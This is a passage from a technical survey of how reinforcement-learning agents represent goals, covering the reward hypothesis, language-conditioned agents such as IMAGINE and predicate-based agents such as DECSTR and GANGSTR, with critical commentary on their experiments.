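Reinforcement learning has long relied on the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what this requires. They take a goal to be a preference between histories, or between lotteries whose prizes are histories. A Markov reward can represent the preference if and only if it meets five conditions:

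1. **Completeness.** For any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

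The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility for each whole history. A designer could then reward each step by the utility it adds, but working that out may require a memory of everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes this need. With it, the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

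where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount factor.

The two-room task breaks the fifth condition, under which an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. After red in room A, green is better than red in room B, but after green in room A, red is better. The task with doors that swing shut also breaks the condition, because opening the yellow door has value only after opening the purple one.

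Some goals about risk fail in the same way. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a payment of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If the goal penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should always choose the payment that brings the total to 1. To do this it has to remember the first payment, so adding that payment to the state fixes the problem.

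Constraints on averages are harder to accommodate because they violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking at most one per day on average. A careful routine delivers four a day and breaks one. A fast routine delivers ten and breaks two, which isn't allowed, so the careful routine is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each day and stays idle on heads. The careful routine then averages two deliveries and half a breakage. The fast one averages five deliveries and one breakage, which is allowed, so it is now better. A memory of the current day doesn't fix this, because the limit applies to the average over many days, and no single day's history satisfies or violates it.

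One alternative is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some reward with several components picks out that set. In the two rooms, one component can count red presses and another green presses. Requiring both totals above zero selects exactly the two acceptable policies, without memory. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power always comes from giving up at least one of the five conditions.

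Abel and colleagues' results apply to goals defined by acceptable behaviour, while Bowling and colleagues' apply to goals defined by outcomes. Outcomes seem closer to what people usually mean by a goal. As Bowling and colleagues argue, if the goal already specifies what to do in every state, the agent has nothing left to work out. Still, some ordinary requests concern behaviour, such as asking a robot to take the same route every day.

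### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use a distinction from linguistics to propose a broader way to compare goal representations. The *form* of a goal is how the agent represents it and how it combines with other goals. Its *meaning* is what it refers to, which in reinforcement learning they take to be a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward changes the form of the goal but not its meaning, because the preference between policies stays the same.

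Their main example shows why an agent should combine goals before choosing actions. A rat's goal is to reach a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and its best route bends to one side to collect the blue one. In another situation, its goal is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one, and its best route bends to the other side. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first, it looks for a route that collects all three. A goal-conditioned policy trained on each goal separately therefore can't handle both just by blending its actions.

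Two ways of stating a goal can have the same meaning but differ in how useful they are. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" require roughly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for, because planning can start with a single dish. Intermediate rewards can also help an agent without changing the goal, but only in a particular form. Abel and Ho consider a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself each day she improves on the day before. If there is no penalty for getting slower, she can collect rewards forever by slowing down and speeding up again. A matching penalty prevents this.

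In these terms, the random numbers and exact distances that stood for maze cells were two forms with the same meaning. The expressivity theorems are about meaning, and training cannot overcome the limits they establish. As originally stated, one of these theorems is that some environments contain a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho overstate it when they say this is true of every finite environment. In an environment with one state and two actions, every possible set of policies has a reward that expresses it.

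### Goals as programs

Many of the goals that people invent for fun combine an order of events, a rule to observe and a score to maximise. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, model the games that people make up as programs that return a reward. A made-up game of throwing balls into a bin shows how such a program can work:

1. Wait until the player lets go of a ball while standing behind a line.
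2. Follow the ball until it stops moving.
3. If it stopped in the bin, add one point, or two if it hit the wall on the way.
4. Repeat until the player has thrown every ball, and return the total.

The score can't be determined from the final state, because a ball dropped into the bin by hand looks the same there as one thrown from behind the line. Like a reward machine, the program follows events as they happen, but it can also count and do arithmetic. Abel and Ho list reward programs as more expressive than Markov rewards and note that these programs can describe events over time and combine parts. A person can make a new game by replacing the bin with a basket and leaving the rest unchanged.

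A program can serve as both halves of a goal in Colas and colleagues' definition. Its text is the encoding, and running it gives the goal-achievement function, so the two match exactly, which a learned encoding can't guarantee. But programs are awkward inputs for a policy because similar programs may not require similar behaviour. Changing one "and" to "or", for example, barely alters the text but may change the game completely. The program also needs reliable detectors for conditions such as "in the bin", and building them may take most of the effort on a physical robot.

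### Goals that determine the states

All these approaches begin with a description of the world and define goals in terms of it. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose instead that an agent's goal determines what it treats as a state. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that different objects count as cups because someone who wants to drink can use any of them. The objects need not have anything else in common.

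Amir and colleagues (2025) develop the idea. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference between distributions of histories. Histories that are equally good for the goal form one *telic state*. Suppose six routes lead from a person's home to the park. If she only wants to get there, all six belong to one telic state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her café form one telic state and the rest form another. The agent learns by changing its policy so that the histories it produces become statistically closer to those in the desired telic state.

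The goal can change too. In a simulation, an agent on a line could adjust its usual behaviour only by a limited amount at a time. When the target region moved from 2 to 2.5, the agent could no longer reach it in a single adjustment. The algorithm then added an intermediate region to the goal, and the agent could reach the target in two adjustments. This is a neat way to generate subgoals, but the example has one dimension and the agent knows in advance how its policy affects where it ends up.

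There is little evidence from animals so far. The 2023 paper reanalysed data from rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar solution, one of which delivered either more liquid or the same liquid sooner. Amir and colleagues fitted a goal to each rat and found that these goals gave more weight to larger and faster deliveries than goals fitted to simulated rats choosing at random. Any theory in which rats value sugar would also predict this. Testing the proposal itself would require finding out whether rats group their experiences differently when their goal changes.

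Grouping histories by how good they are can also discard information the agent needs to choose its actions. In the version where the policy receives only the current telic state, an agent that wants to leave a maze treats all histories that haven't yet reached the exit as the same state, so it can't choose left in one corridor and right in another. Amir and colleagues accept that the grouping loses information and may not be optimal. For the doors, a reward machine avoids this problem by keeping "start" and "purple opened" separate, because they call for different actions even though neither counts as success.

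An agent with many goals may also need the discarded details later. Someone who remembers only that all six routes lead to the park can't work out which ones pass the café. Hindsight relabelling needs such details to find its substitute goals. Amir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn by replaying stored experiences, and an agent that stores them in full can regroup them when its goal changes. But it needs a record of its observations and actions that doesn't depend on any one goal. The 2023 paper acknowledges that it assumes such a record, and suggests that goals may also shape perception and action.

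## What does language add as a goal space, and what does it cost?

A sentence can name a set of states, an order of events or a score to beat, so people can put almost any goal into words. An agent with sentences as goals must learn which situations fit which sentences. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020) introduced an agent called IMAGINE, which learns this from descriptions of what it has just done and then invents further goals by recombining the words. IMAGINE is now dated and its language is tiny, but it is still useful to study because its designers changed its parts one at a time, which helps show where the benefits came from.

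### Learning from descriptions

IMAGINE acts in a simulated world called Playground, a flat square in which it moves a hand. Each scene contains three objects, drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Every object is red, blue or green. The agent can grasp objects and make some of them grow. Animals grow when it brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. The agent receives a list of each object's features instead of an image, and nothing in the list marks a cactus as a plant.

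A simple grammar generates 256 achievable goals. A few are about places ("go bottom left"), and the rest are about grasping ("grasp red cat") or growing ("grow any red thing"). A program called the social partner plays the role of a parent, and training runs like this:

1. The agent picks a goal sentence, such as "grasp red rose". At the very start it knows no sentences, so it pursues a random vector.
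2. The partner puts a red rose in the scene and fills the other places with random objects. If the goal is to grow something, the partner also adds food or water.
3. The agent acts. Suppose that it ends up holding a blue cat instead.
4. The partner describes the result with every sentence in its repertoire that fits, such as "you grasp blue cat" and "you grasp any blue thing". The agent drops the word "you" and adds the rest to its known goals.
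5. The agent stores the final state as a success for those sentences and as a failure for all the other sentences it knows.
6. From these examples it learns a goal-achievement function. It also trains its policy by hindsight relabelling, and uses the function to find sentences that fit what happened.

The goal-achievement function is a classifier that takes a state and a sentence. One network turns the sentence into a goal embedding g of 100 numbers. For each object i, a second network N computes a score between 0 and 1:

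rᵢ = N(sᵢ ⊙ α(g))

Here sᵢ lists the features of the object and of the agent's body, α(g) is a list of weights between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The weights let the function ignore features that don't matter for the goal. The function returns 1 if any object scores above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Because the same network scores every object, what it learns about "red" from a cat can carry over to a sofa.

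The final size of a cat doesn't show whether the agent made it grow. Colas and colleagues therefore include in the state sᵢ how much each feature has changed since the start of the episode.

Once the function works, the agent can judge its own attempts without the partner. Some earlier agents also learned to judge whether a situation fits a sentence, but they needed an expert's dataset or advance knowledge of how the environment works.

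### Inventing goals by swapping words

IMAGINE treats two words as interchangeable if two known sentences differ only in those words. Because "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", a goal that the partner never mentions. The agent can achieve this goal by watering the tree. The same rule produces "grow red lamp", which is impossible, and nonsense such as "go left right".

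The researchers kept 64 of the 256 goals out of the partner's descriptions to test the agent on sentences it had never heard. From the other 192, the rule generates 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 (41%, although the paper gives 45%) are held-out goals, and the other 80 are impossible or meaningless.

The held-out goals differ greatly in difficulty:

| Held-out goals | Example | Number | Success before the agent invents goals |
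|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings of colour and object | Grasp red tree | 4 | High |
| An object whose name the partner never uses | Grasp blue flower | 8 | Low |
| Grasping, with the word "animal" | Grasp any animal | 4 | High |
| Grasping a fly | Grasp green fly | 4 | High |
| Growing plants or "living things" | Grow green tree | 44 | Half at best |

The agent succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes on the goals that the partner described. Its average success on the held-out goals over ten runs was 51% without invented goals and 76% with them.

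Most of this improvement probably comes from a single discovery. An agent would average 53%, close to the actual 51%, if it always succeeded on the 12 goals marked "high", never on the 8 flower goals and half the time on the other 44. Inventing goals can't help with flowers, because the word isn't in the agent's vocabulary, and the 12 easy goals leave little room for improvement. So nearly all of the gain must come from the plants.

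At first, the agent treats plants like animals and brings them food or water equally often. When it sets itself the goal "grow green tree", its goal-achievement function returns 1 only if the tree has grown, so the policy gradually shifts towards bringing water. This depends on the function recognising growth in plants, although its training examples of growth include only animals. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper (2020), one reviewer suggests as a general explanation that it is easier to learn to recognise success at new goals than to learn to achieve them. The partner never described plants growing, but it also helped by placing water in the scene whenever the agent chose to grow a plant.

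Colas and colleagues compared word swapping with other ways of inventing goals:

| Invented goals | Success on held-out goals, compared with no invented goals |
|---|---|
| Sentences from word swapping | Higher |
| Held-out goals only, including the flower goals | Higher, about the same as word swapping |
| A random half of the sentences from word swapping | Higher |
| Sentences from word swapping, with twice as many useless ones | No clear difference |
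| Random strings of known words | No clear difference |

In the third case, success also improved on plant goals that the agent had not invented, so practice on some sentences helped with similar ones. The fourth case shows a risk with larger vocabularies. Impossible goals did little harm when they made up about 60% of the invented sentences, but the benefit disappeared when they made up about three quarters. An agent could reduce this harm by choosing goals by learning progress, since it would make no progress on impossible goals such as growing a lamp, but IMAGINE doesn't do this.

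The impossible goals changed how the agent explored. It often carried food or water to furniture. The researchers compare this to a child feeding a doll and count it as interesting exploration. That is reasonable for an agent that can't know in advance what grows, but it means higher exploration scores don't always reflect useful discoveries.

The design of the policy mattered too. IMAGINE's policy, like its goal-achievement function, processes each object separately with a shared network. When the researchers replaced it with a policy that processes the whole scene at once, success on held-out goals was 15% when the agent invented goals and 17% when it didn't. Its success rate was only 40% even on goals the partner had described. Recombining words evidently helps an agent little unless it can also recombine what it has learned about objects.

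### What sentences offer over states

*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) objects to using complete end states as goals because, like photographs, they include things the agent can't control. An agent given such a goal may try to change the colour of the sky, which the language goal "go to the garden" leaves out.

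This is a good argument against using whole images as goals, but not against goals that list a few features, since a target position for the red block also ignores the sky. Unlike such lists, sentences can make different features matter for different goals. "Go top" concerns only the agent's position, while "grow any red thing" concerns the colour and change in size of any object in the scene. With target features, an engineer usually chooses which features matter once for the whole goal space.

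Complete states would also work badly as goals in Playground, where no action can turn three red cats into a dog and a lion. Colas and colleagues therefore didn't compare IMAGINE with agents such as RIG and Skew-Fit, which imagine goal images. They add that the two kinds of agent solve different problems, since agents with language goals don't train to reach exact states. Both reasons are fair, but they mean the experiments don't directly test the advantage of language goals over state goals.

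Words can also be recombined into new goals, such as "grow green tree". Teodorescu and colleagues want agents to exploit this in text-based games, where observations, actions and goals are all text. This makes it simpler to match a goal to what has happened. They also point out that such a goal space can be far too large to explore. Many combinations are impossible, and an agent may meet a complex goal only once, so it has to learn from very few examples.

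Finally, people can state and read language goals. Someone who sees that an agent is pursuing "grow red lamp" can tell at once that the goal is impossible, which nobody could tell from a goal written as 100 numbers. But the agent may not interpret a sentence as a person would. In a separate test on recorded attempts, IMAGINE's goal-achievement function had an F1 score of 0.98 on sentences from training and 0.64 on held-out ones. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed successes, and a perfect score is 1. So the function still made many mistakes on the kind of sentence that the agent invents for itself.

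### Speech as a tool for thought

IMAGINE is also part of a larger argument about how minds develop, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) take from Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*. According to Vygotsky, parents first talk a child through a task, directing its attention and breaking the task into steps. The child later talks itself through similar tasks aloud (*private speech*). This speech becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent (*inner speech*), and the child can then give itself the kind of help it used to get from others.

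Colas and colleagues propose that artificial agents should develop in the same two stages. An agent first learns to use what others tell it, and then learns to produce similar language for itself, which might include plans, explanations, goals or descriptions of its own behaviour. In one line of work they cite, generating explanations as an extra task helped agents learn about causes and relations in odd-one-out puzzles.

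IMAGINE is an example of an agent that produces its own goals. It is hard to think of a new goal by altering coordinates or pixels, but easy to do so by replacing a word in a sentence. The agent therefore invents goals in language, then uses its goal-achievement function to judge whether the world matches the new sentence. The partner also passes on some of its culture to the agent, because the invented goals reuse the partner's categories and its interest in grasping and growing things.

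The experiments support part of this. Recombined sentences were useful to practise on and random ones weren't, so the structure the agent took from the partner's language helped. But IMAGINE doesn't learn to talk to itself, because engineers wrote the word-swapping rule in advance. Sigaud, Colas and colleagues describe IMAGINE as internalising the partner's language, yet they mark it as lacking internalisation in their own checklist of children's abilities.

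It is also unclear whether the benefit depends on language. If the partner labelled outcomes with codes for an action, a colour and an object, the agent could swap parts of the codes in the same way. The experiments compare good sentences with bad ones, so they can't separate the effect of language from the effect of any goal encoding with interchangeable parts.

The evidence from people is also hard to interpret. Children who can produce phrases like "at the left of the blue wall" are better at finding their way in places where such phrases apply. A NeurIPS reviewer asked how anyone could separate the effect of learning language from that of growing up in general, and objected that children who narrate what they are doing don't necessarily do it differently. Colas and colleagues also cite experiments in which adults navigated less well while a speaking task occupied their inner speech. Age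 can't explain that result, but the speaking task may simply have distracted them.

### Somebody has to describe

IMAGINE's partner gives descriptions instead of instructions. Sigaud and colleagues explain that they chose this because parents often describe what an infant is doing and rarely give a command followed by a reward. Descriptions are also practical when nobody yet knows what the agent can do, since the speaker only has to report what happened.

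Descriptions require somebody to watch the agent. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for a real case in which a person is available to describe outcomes but not to say whether the agent has achieved its goal. The best reply is that a description contains more information. When the agent aims for a red rose and ends up with a blue cat, a judge can only say "no". A describer names several goals that the agent has achieved, and if the description is complete, the agent can also infer which of its known goals it hasn't.

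IMAGINE can also learn from fewer descriptions. When the partner described only a tenth of the episodes, spread throughout training, IMAGINE did about as well on held-out goals as an agent that heard descriptions after every episode but didn't invent goals. It did better than that agent when the partner described only the first tenth of the episodes, and matched it when the partner gave just one true and one false sentence per episode. Each test used five runs.

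This would still be a lot of work for a person. The researchers call 48,000 episodes the halfway point of training, so a tenth of training is nearly 10,000 episodes. The simulated partner also never makes a mistake, and the researchers left unreliable descriptions to future work. Their results are good evidence that descriptions can become rarer as the agent learns, but weaker evidence that a human could provide enough of them.

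### No words, no goals

An agent whose only goals are sentences can't practise pursuing goals until it has heard some sentences. Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) list this as one drawback of the approach in *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, because infants act towards goals before they can speak.

In practice, a robot that waits for its first descriptions wastes time it could spend practising. RIG could practise on goals from its own camera images with nobody present. An agent could have both language goals and goals of this kind, and IMAGINE's learning method doesn't rule this out. Its designers would then have to connect the two, so that practice at reaching positions also helps the agent follow sentences. DECSTR does this by first practising on relations between objects, then learning which relations each sentence describes.

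### One sentence, one way of doing it

"Put red close to green" describes many layouts, but a policy that receives this sentence directly tends to produce only one of them. Without randomness, the policy always takes the same actions for the same sentence and scene, and adding randomness produces only small variations. Colas and colleagues expect such an agent to simply push the red block towards the green one, although building a pyramid or a pile would also satisfy the sentence.

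In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020) add that the agent then has no alternative plan when its first attempt fails. This is the more serious problem, because a person who wants the blocks close together may not care how the agent does it. If a failed attempt moves the blocks, the policy will respond to the new scene with different actions. But if the gripper stops short of the block and nothing moves, the agent may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. DECSTR can instead choose another layout that fits the sentence.

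### From templates to ordinary language

IMAGINE's 256 sentences all follow a few patterns. One NeurIPS reviewer called the language technically natural but very constrained, and the conference's meta-review (2020) described the environment as "quite simplistic". Sigaud and colleagues go further and call the language "more indexical than symbolic", because its words don't form a system. Each sentence points to a kind of outcome, and the agent learns how words relate to one another only from those outcomes. For example, a speaker who had never seen a flower might still know that it is a plant and needs water, but IMAGINE cannot learn this from other words.

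The researchers avoided pretrained language models because they wanted to study an agent that starts without knowing any language. The small vocabulary is therefore reasonable for an experiment about development, but it is a much bigger drawback in an agent that is supposed to take requests from people.

Later systems mostly dropped the template sentences and used pretrained models. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) tested LMA3, an early successor to IMAGINE, in a text-based kitchen. After each episode, ChatGPT reads the record of what the agent did and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. ChatGPT also judges whether the agent has achieved a given goal, and suggests new ones. Because it reads the whole record, it can check goals that depend on the order of events, such as bringing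 an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. IMAGINE's function couldn't check such goals because it compares only the final state with the first.

LMA3 does not need a human or a hand-written program to describe its behaviour. But the kitchen was the same in every episode and everything in it was text, so LMA3 did not have to connect words to camera images and movements. LMA3 also provides much less evidence about how a child might learn what words mean, because ChatGPT had learned this from human writing before the agent started acting.

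In robotics, *vision-language-action models* (VLAs) now let people give instructions in ordinary language instead of template sentences. A VLA is a robot policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that turns camera images and an instruction into actions. But a policy that receives the instruction directly may still carry it out in only one way.

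## Can a layer of predicates connect sensorimotor goals with language?

An agent that turns sentences directly into movements can't practise until it has heard some language, and it tends to carry out each sentence in only one way. Akakzia and colleagues try to solve both problems with a layer of *predicates* between the words and the movements. A predicate is a yes-or-no property of objects, such as "red is close to blue". They call this design the Language-Goal-Behavior architecture, and they built an agent called DECSTR to test it.

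DECSTR learns in two stages. It first practises with predicates alone, then learns which combinations of them fit each sentence. Given an instruction, it picks a combination that fits and uses its skills from the first stage to achieve it.

### Three blocks in nine bits

DECSTR controls a simulated robot arm with a red, a green and a blue block in front of it. Two predicates describe the scene, "close" and "above". "Close" is the same in both directions, so three blocks give three bits, one for each pair. "Above" depends on the order, so it gives six. Together the nine bits form a *configuration*. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible strings of nine bits, but only 35 of them describe something the blocks can physically do:

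| Arrangement | Configurations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All three blocks on the table | 8 | Each of the three pairs is either close or not |
| One block on another, the third on the table | 18 | Six choices of top and bottom block, with the third far from both, close to the bottom one only, or close to both |
| Pyramid, with one block resting on two | 3 | Any block can be on top |
| Tower of three | 6 | Six possible orders |

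The other 477 include contradictions, such as red above blue and blue above red at once. DECSTR starts without a list of possible configurations and has to discover them by moving the blocks.

A configuration specifies all nine relations, so it is a less abstract goal than "red is close to blue" alone, but it works better with hindsight relabelling. When the only relational goal was "red next to blue", most failed attempts were useless for relabelling. With full configurations, every final state satisfies exactly one goal, which a program can compute from the blocks' positions. Each configuration still does not specify exact positions, so infinitely many layouts satisfy it.

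### Practising without words

DECSTR sets itself goals from the configurations it has already seen. It sorts them into five groups of equal size by when it discovered them, since it usually finds easy configurations first. For each group i it tracks its success rate C and its learning progress LP, the difference between its recent and its earlier success rates. The probability of choosing a goal from the group is

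P_i = (1 − C_i) · |LP_i| / Σ_j (1 − C_j) · |LP_j|

This resembles Baranes and Oudeyer's rule, but the factor (1 − C) also favours groups in which the agent still fails often. If DECSTR is improving equally fast in two groups, but succeeds 80% of the time in one and 20% in the other, it practises the harder group four times as often.

After an initial period, a program started 21% of DECSTR's episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and it put a block in the gripper in half of them. The agent did significantly worse without this help. It also did worse without its rule for choosing goals, or with an ordinary network in place of its own, which processes each pair of blocks separately.

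DECSTR eventually mastered all 35 configurations, but took about 1.24 million episodes to reach an average success rate of 95%. Its design matches the observation that infants pursue goals before they speak, but isn't evidence about how they do so, because the researchers chose the order of the two stages.

### From a sentence to a movement

In the second stage, a programmed partner watches DECSTR and describes one change in each episode, using one of 102 sentences such as "put red close to blue" or "remove green from blue". This produces 5,000 records, each containing the starting configuration, the sentence and the final configuration.

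These records train a *language-conditioned goal generator*. It is a variational autoencoder, like the one in RIG, except that its encoder and decoder also receive the starting configuration and the sentence. After training, the agent needs only the decoder. For "put red close to blue", it works like this:

1. The blocks start far apart on the table, so the configuration is 000000000.
2. A small network turns the sentence into a vector.
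3. The program draws 27 random numbers. From these, the sentence vector and the starting configuration, the decoder computes nine values between 0 and 1, one for each bit. They might give 010000000, in which red and blue are close and nothing else is true.
4. The goal-conditioned policy receives this configuration as its goal, along with the current configuration and the positions and velocities of the blocks and the gripper. It then moves the gripper, for example to push red towards blue.
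5. If the final configuration doesn't match the goal, the program draws new random numbers and the agent tries again from wherever the blocks now are.

Another draw in step 3 can give a different goal for the same sentence:

| Configuration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 010000000 | Red and blue close together, green apart |
| 010001000 | Red on top of blue, green apart |
| 111010010 | A pyramid with green resting on red and blue |

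About two dozen of the 35 configurations have red close to blue, so the variety comes mainly from the choice of goal and doesn't require random movements. It also gives the agent an alternative if the gripper can't get a good hold on red, because the agent may then draw a goal that requires moving blue or green first.

The generator also lets people combine sentences. The agent collects the set of configurations that fit each sentence, then takes the intersection of two sets for "and", the union for "or", and the remaining known configurations for "not".

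Drawing goals at random can make the task harder than necessary, though. The policy can reach a given configuration through an easy layout, but the generator doesn't favor easy configurations. It may produce the pyramid when a single push would be enough. The goal may also require moving the green block, which the person never mentioned and probably expected to stay where it was. One remedy would be to draw several configurations and choose the one that changes the fewest bits, at least for the first attempt.

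### Comparison with a policy that receives the sentence

Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent whose policy received the sentence directly. This agent used the same learning algorithm and kind of network as DECSTR, and it got its success signal from a program.

| Measure | DECSTR | Policy that receives the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one instruction, one attempt | 89% | 76% |
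| Success on one instruction, up to five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Random instructions completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Different final configurations when repeating an instruction 50 times | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row includes only instructions the other agent could follow. DECSTR also succeeded on 74% of logical combinations of sentences at the first attempt and 94% within five. The other agent couldn't attempt these because it has no sets of goals to combine.

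The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the other agent learned to move blocks together or apart but never to stack them. Of the 102 sentences, 24 are instructions to put one block on top of another. An agent that failed on only these would score 76% and complete about 3.25 random instructions in a row, so one missing skill explains nearly all of the difference. The agent's failure to stack may have little to do with language. Akakzia and colleagues report training it for 14,000 episodes, about a hundredth of what DECSTR needed to master its configurations. If that figure isn't a misprint, the agent may have had too little practice.

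The difference in variety is more convincing, because it holds for sentences that both agents could follow. The benefit of switching goals after a failure is less certain. Repeated attempts raised DECSTR's success from 89% to 99%, but the researchers didn't test an agent that made five attempts at the same configuration. A second attempt at the same goal might also have worked.

### Comparison with block positions

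A second comparison kept the two stages but replaced configurations with target coordinates for the three blocks. For each configuration, a program picked random coordinates that satisfied it, and the agent had to put every block within 5 cm of its target.

This agent learned faster, reaching 95% success after about 708,000 episodes. It had more informative feedback, including partial credit for each block in the right place. But DECSTR reached its goals in about 13 fewer steps and moved the blocks about 26 cm less, because it could use any layout that met the goal.

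The larger difference appeared when the researchers trained a generator to turn sentences into goals. They measured *precision*, the share of generated goals that fit the sentence, and *recall*, the share of all fitting configurations that the generator found in 100 draws.

| Test | Precision, predicates | Recall, predicates | Precision, coordinates | Recall, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configurations and sentences paired in training | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
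| New pairings of a known start and a known sentence | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| New starting configuration | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| New sentence | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| New start and new sentence | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the training records contained only about a fifth of the configurations that fitted a given starting point and sentence, so the predicate generator had learned more than a list of examples. But the "new" sentences differed little from the training sentences. For instance, the researchers withheld "put green on top of red" but kept "put green above red".

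The test's design also favoured predicates. Every sentence describes a change in exactly one of the nine bits, so the generator mostly has to learn which words go with which bit. With coordinates, it has to learn where "close" begins and ends from a few thousand layouts. Training it to minimise squared error also makes it tend to average the training layouts, and an average of several good layouts may not satisfy the sentence. The results are good evidence that predicates help when they match the distinctions people make in their requests, but they don't show how well the architecture would handle requests that make other distinctions.

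### Five blocks and a graph of configurations

*Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to five blocks with an agent called GANGSTR. Five blocks form ten pairs with three bits each, so a configuration has 30 bits. Of the about one billion possible combinations, roughly 70,000 are physically reachable.

An agent that tries to build a tower of five blocks directly will almost never succeed by chance. GANGSTR therefore builds a graph as it practises. Each node is a configuration it has seen, and each edge is a change it can make by moving one block. Every edge has an estimated success rate, which starts at 0.5 and moves 1% of the way towards 1 after a success or towards 0 after a failure.

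To reach a distant configuration, GANGSTR searches the graph for a path and uses the configurations along it as subgoals. It estimates a path's chance of success by multiplying the success rates of its edges. A detour of two steps with rates of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it is safer than a direct step with a rate of 0.5. During training, the agent alternates between the safest path and one of the five shortest, so that it also tests short routes whose rates it hasn't yet estimated well. In evaluations it always takes the safest path.

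Each success or failure changes an estimate only slightly, so GANGSTR needs many attempts for each edge. It ignores colour so that one attempt can inform the estimates for several edges. Putting the red block on the blue one is the same task as putting the green block on the yellow one if the rest of the scene corresponds. Five blocks can swap identities in 120 ways, so up to 120 edges can share their results. The policy uses a *graph neural network*, which passes information between all the blocks and treats them alike whatever their colour.

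The researchers tested 24 goals from each of 11 types of construction, including towers of five and a pyramid beside a stack of two. When the policy received only the final configuration, without the graph, average success fell by more than 45 percentage points. One subgoal raised it by 25 points, and with two the agent did about as well on average as with paths of any length. This is good evidence that predicates are useful for planning as well as for describing goals. All these agents also occasionally received goals from a simulated tutor. Without those goals, GANGSTR never found the tallest towers.

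GANGSTR doesn't use language, because the tutor gives it goals directly as configurations. The evidence that sentences work with a layer of predicates therefore comes from experiments with three blocks, and the evidence for larger constructions comes from GANGSTR. In their survey, Sigaud and colleagues suggest combining these agents' abilities. With five blocks, the generator would have to learn that "put red close to blue" fits thousands of configurations.

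### Who chose the predicates?

DECSTR learns how to move blocks close together, but it doesn't learn for itself that closeness is a relevant relation. Its designers chose the two predicates, wrote the tests that compute them from the blocks' exact positions, and gave the partner sentences that match them. GANGSTR also starts with information about which bits belong to which block.

*Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* (Akakzia, 2022) bases its choice of spatial predicates on Mandler's theory of infant concepts. The theory gives some reason to choose these predicates over others, but evidence that infants notice a relation doesn't establish how near two blocks must be to count as close.

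Akakzia and colleagues accept that the list of predicates depends on the task, but argue that writing a few predicates is easier than writing every goal and its reward function. This is true for blocks, where two short tests produced 35 goals. The argument is weaker for a kitchen, where "clean", "full" and "ready to eat" are all reasonable goals but have no simple tests. Even simpler tasks still use hand-written predicates. *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning* (2026) lists among its limitations that people specified the predicates and their numerical margins.

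Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) remove part of this work in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*. Their robot policy generates a short sequence of movements, along with its confidence that each predicate will hold at each step. A planner uses these predictions to decide whether a skill has worked and what to do next. The robot can therefore judge predicates from camera images instead of exact positions. But people still define the predicates, and for a physical robot they also mark when each one changes in recorded demonstrations.

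### Grouping states by what the agent can reach

An agent could instead discover useful groups of states from its own experience. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023) test this in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* with an algorithm called GARA. A high-level policy chooses a region of the state space as the goal, and a low-level policy tries to reach it.

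GARA's rule is that states belong together if they lead to the same places. Suppose the agent aims at region B from somewhere in region A and acts for k steps. Either every starting state in A should lead into B, or none should. If only some do, A mixes states that differ in a way that matters, and GARA splits it:

1. The agent explores, using its current regions as goals.
2. A neural network learns to predict where the agent will be after aiming at a given region for k steps.
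3. A verification program works out, approximately, where the network's predictions fall for a whole starting region at once.
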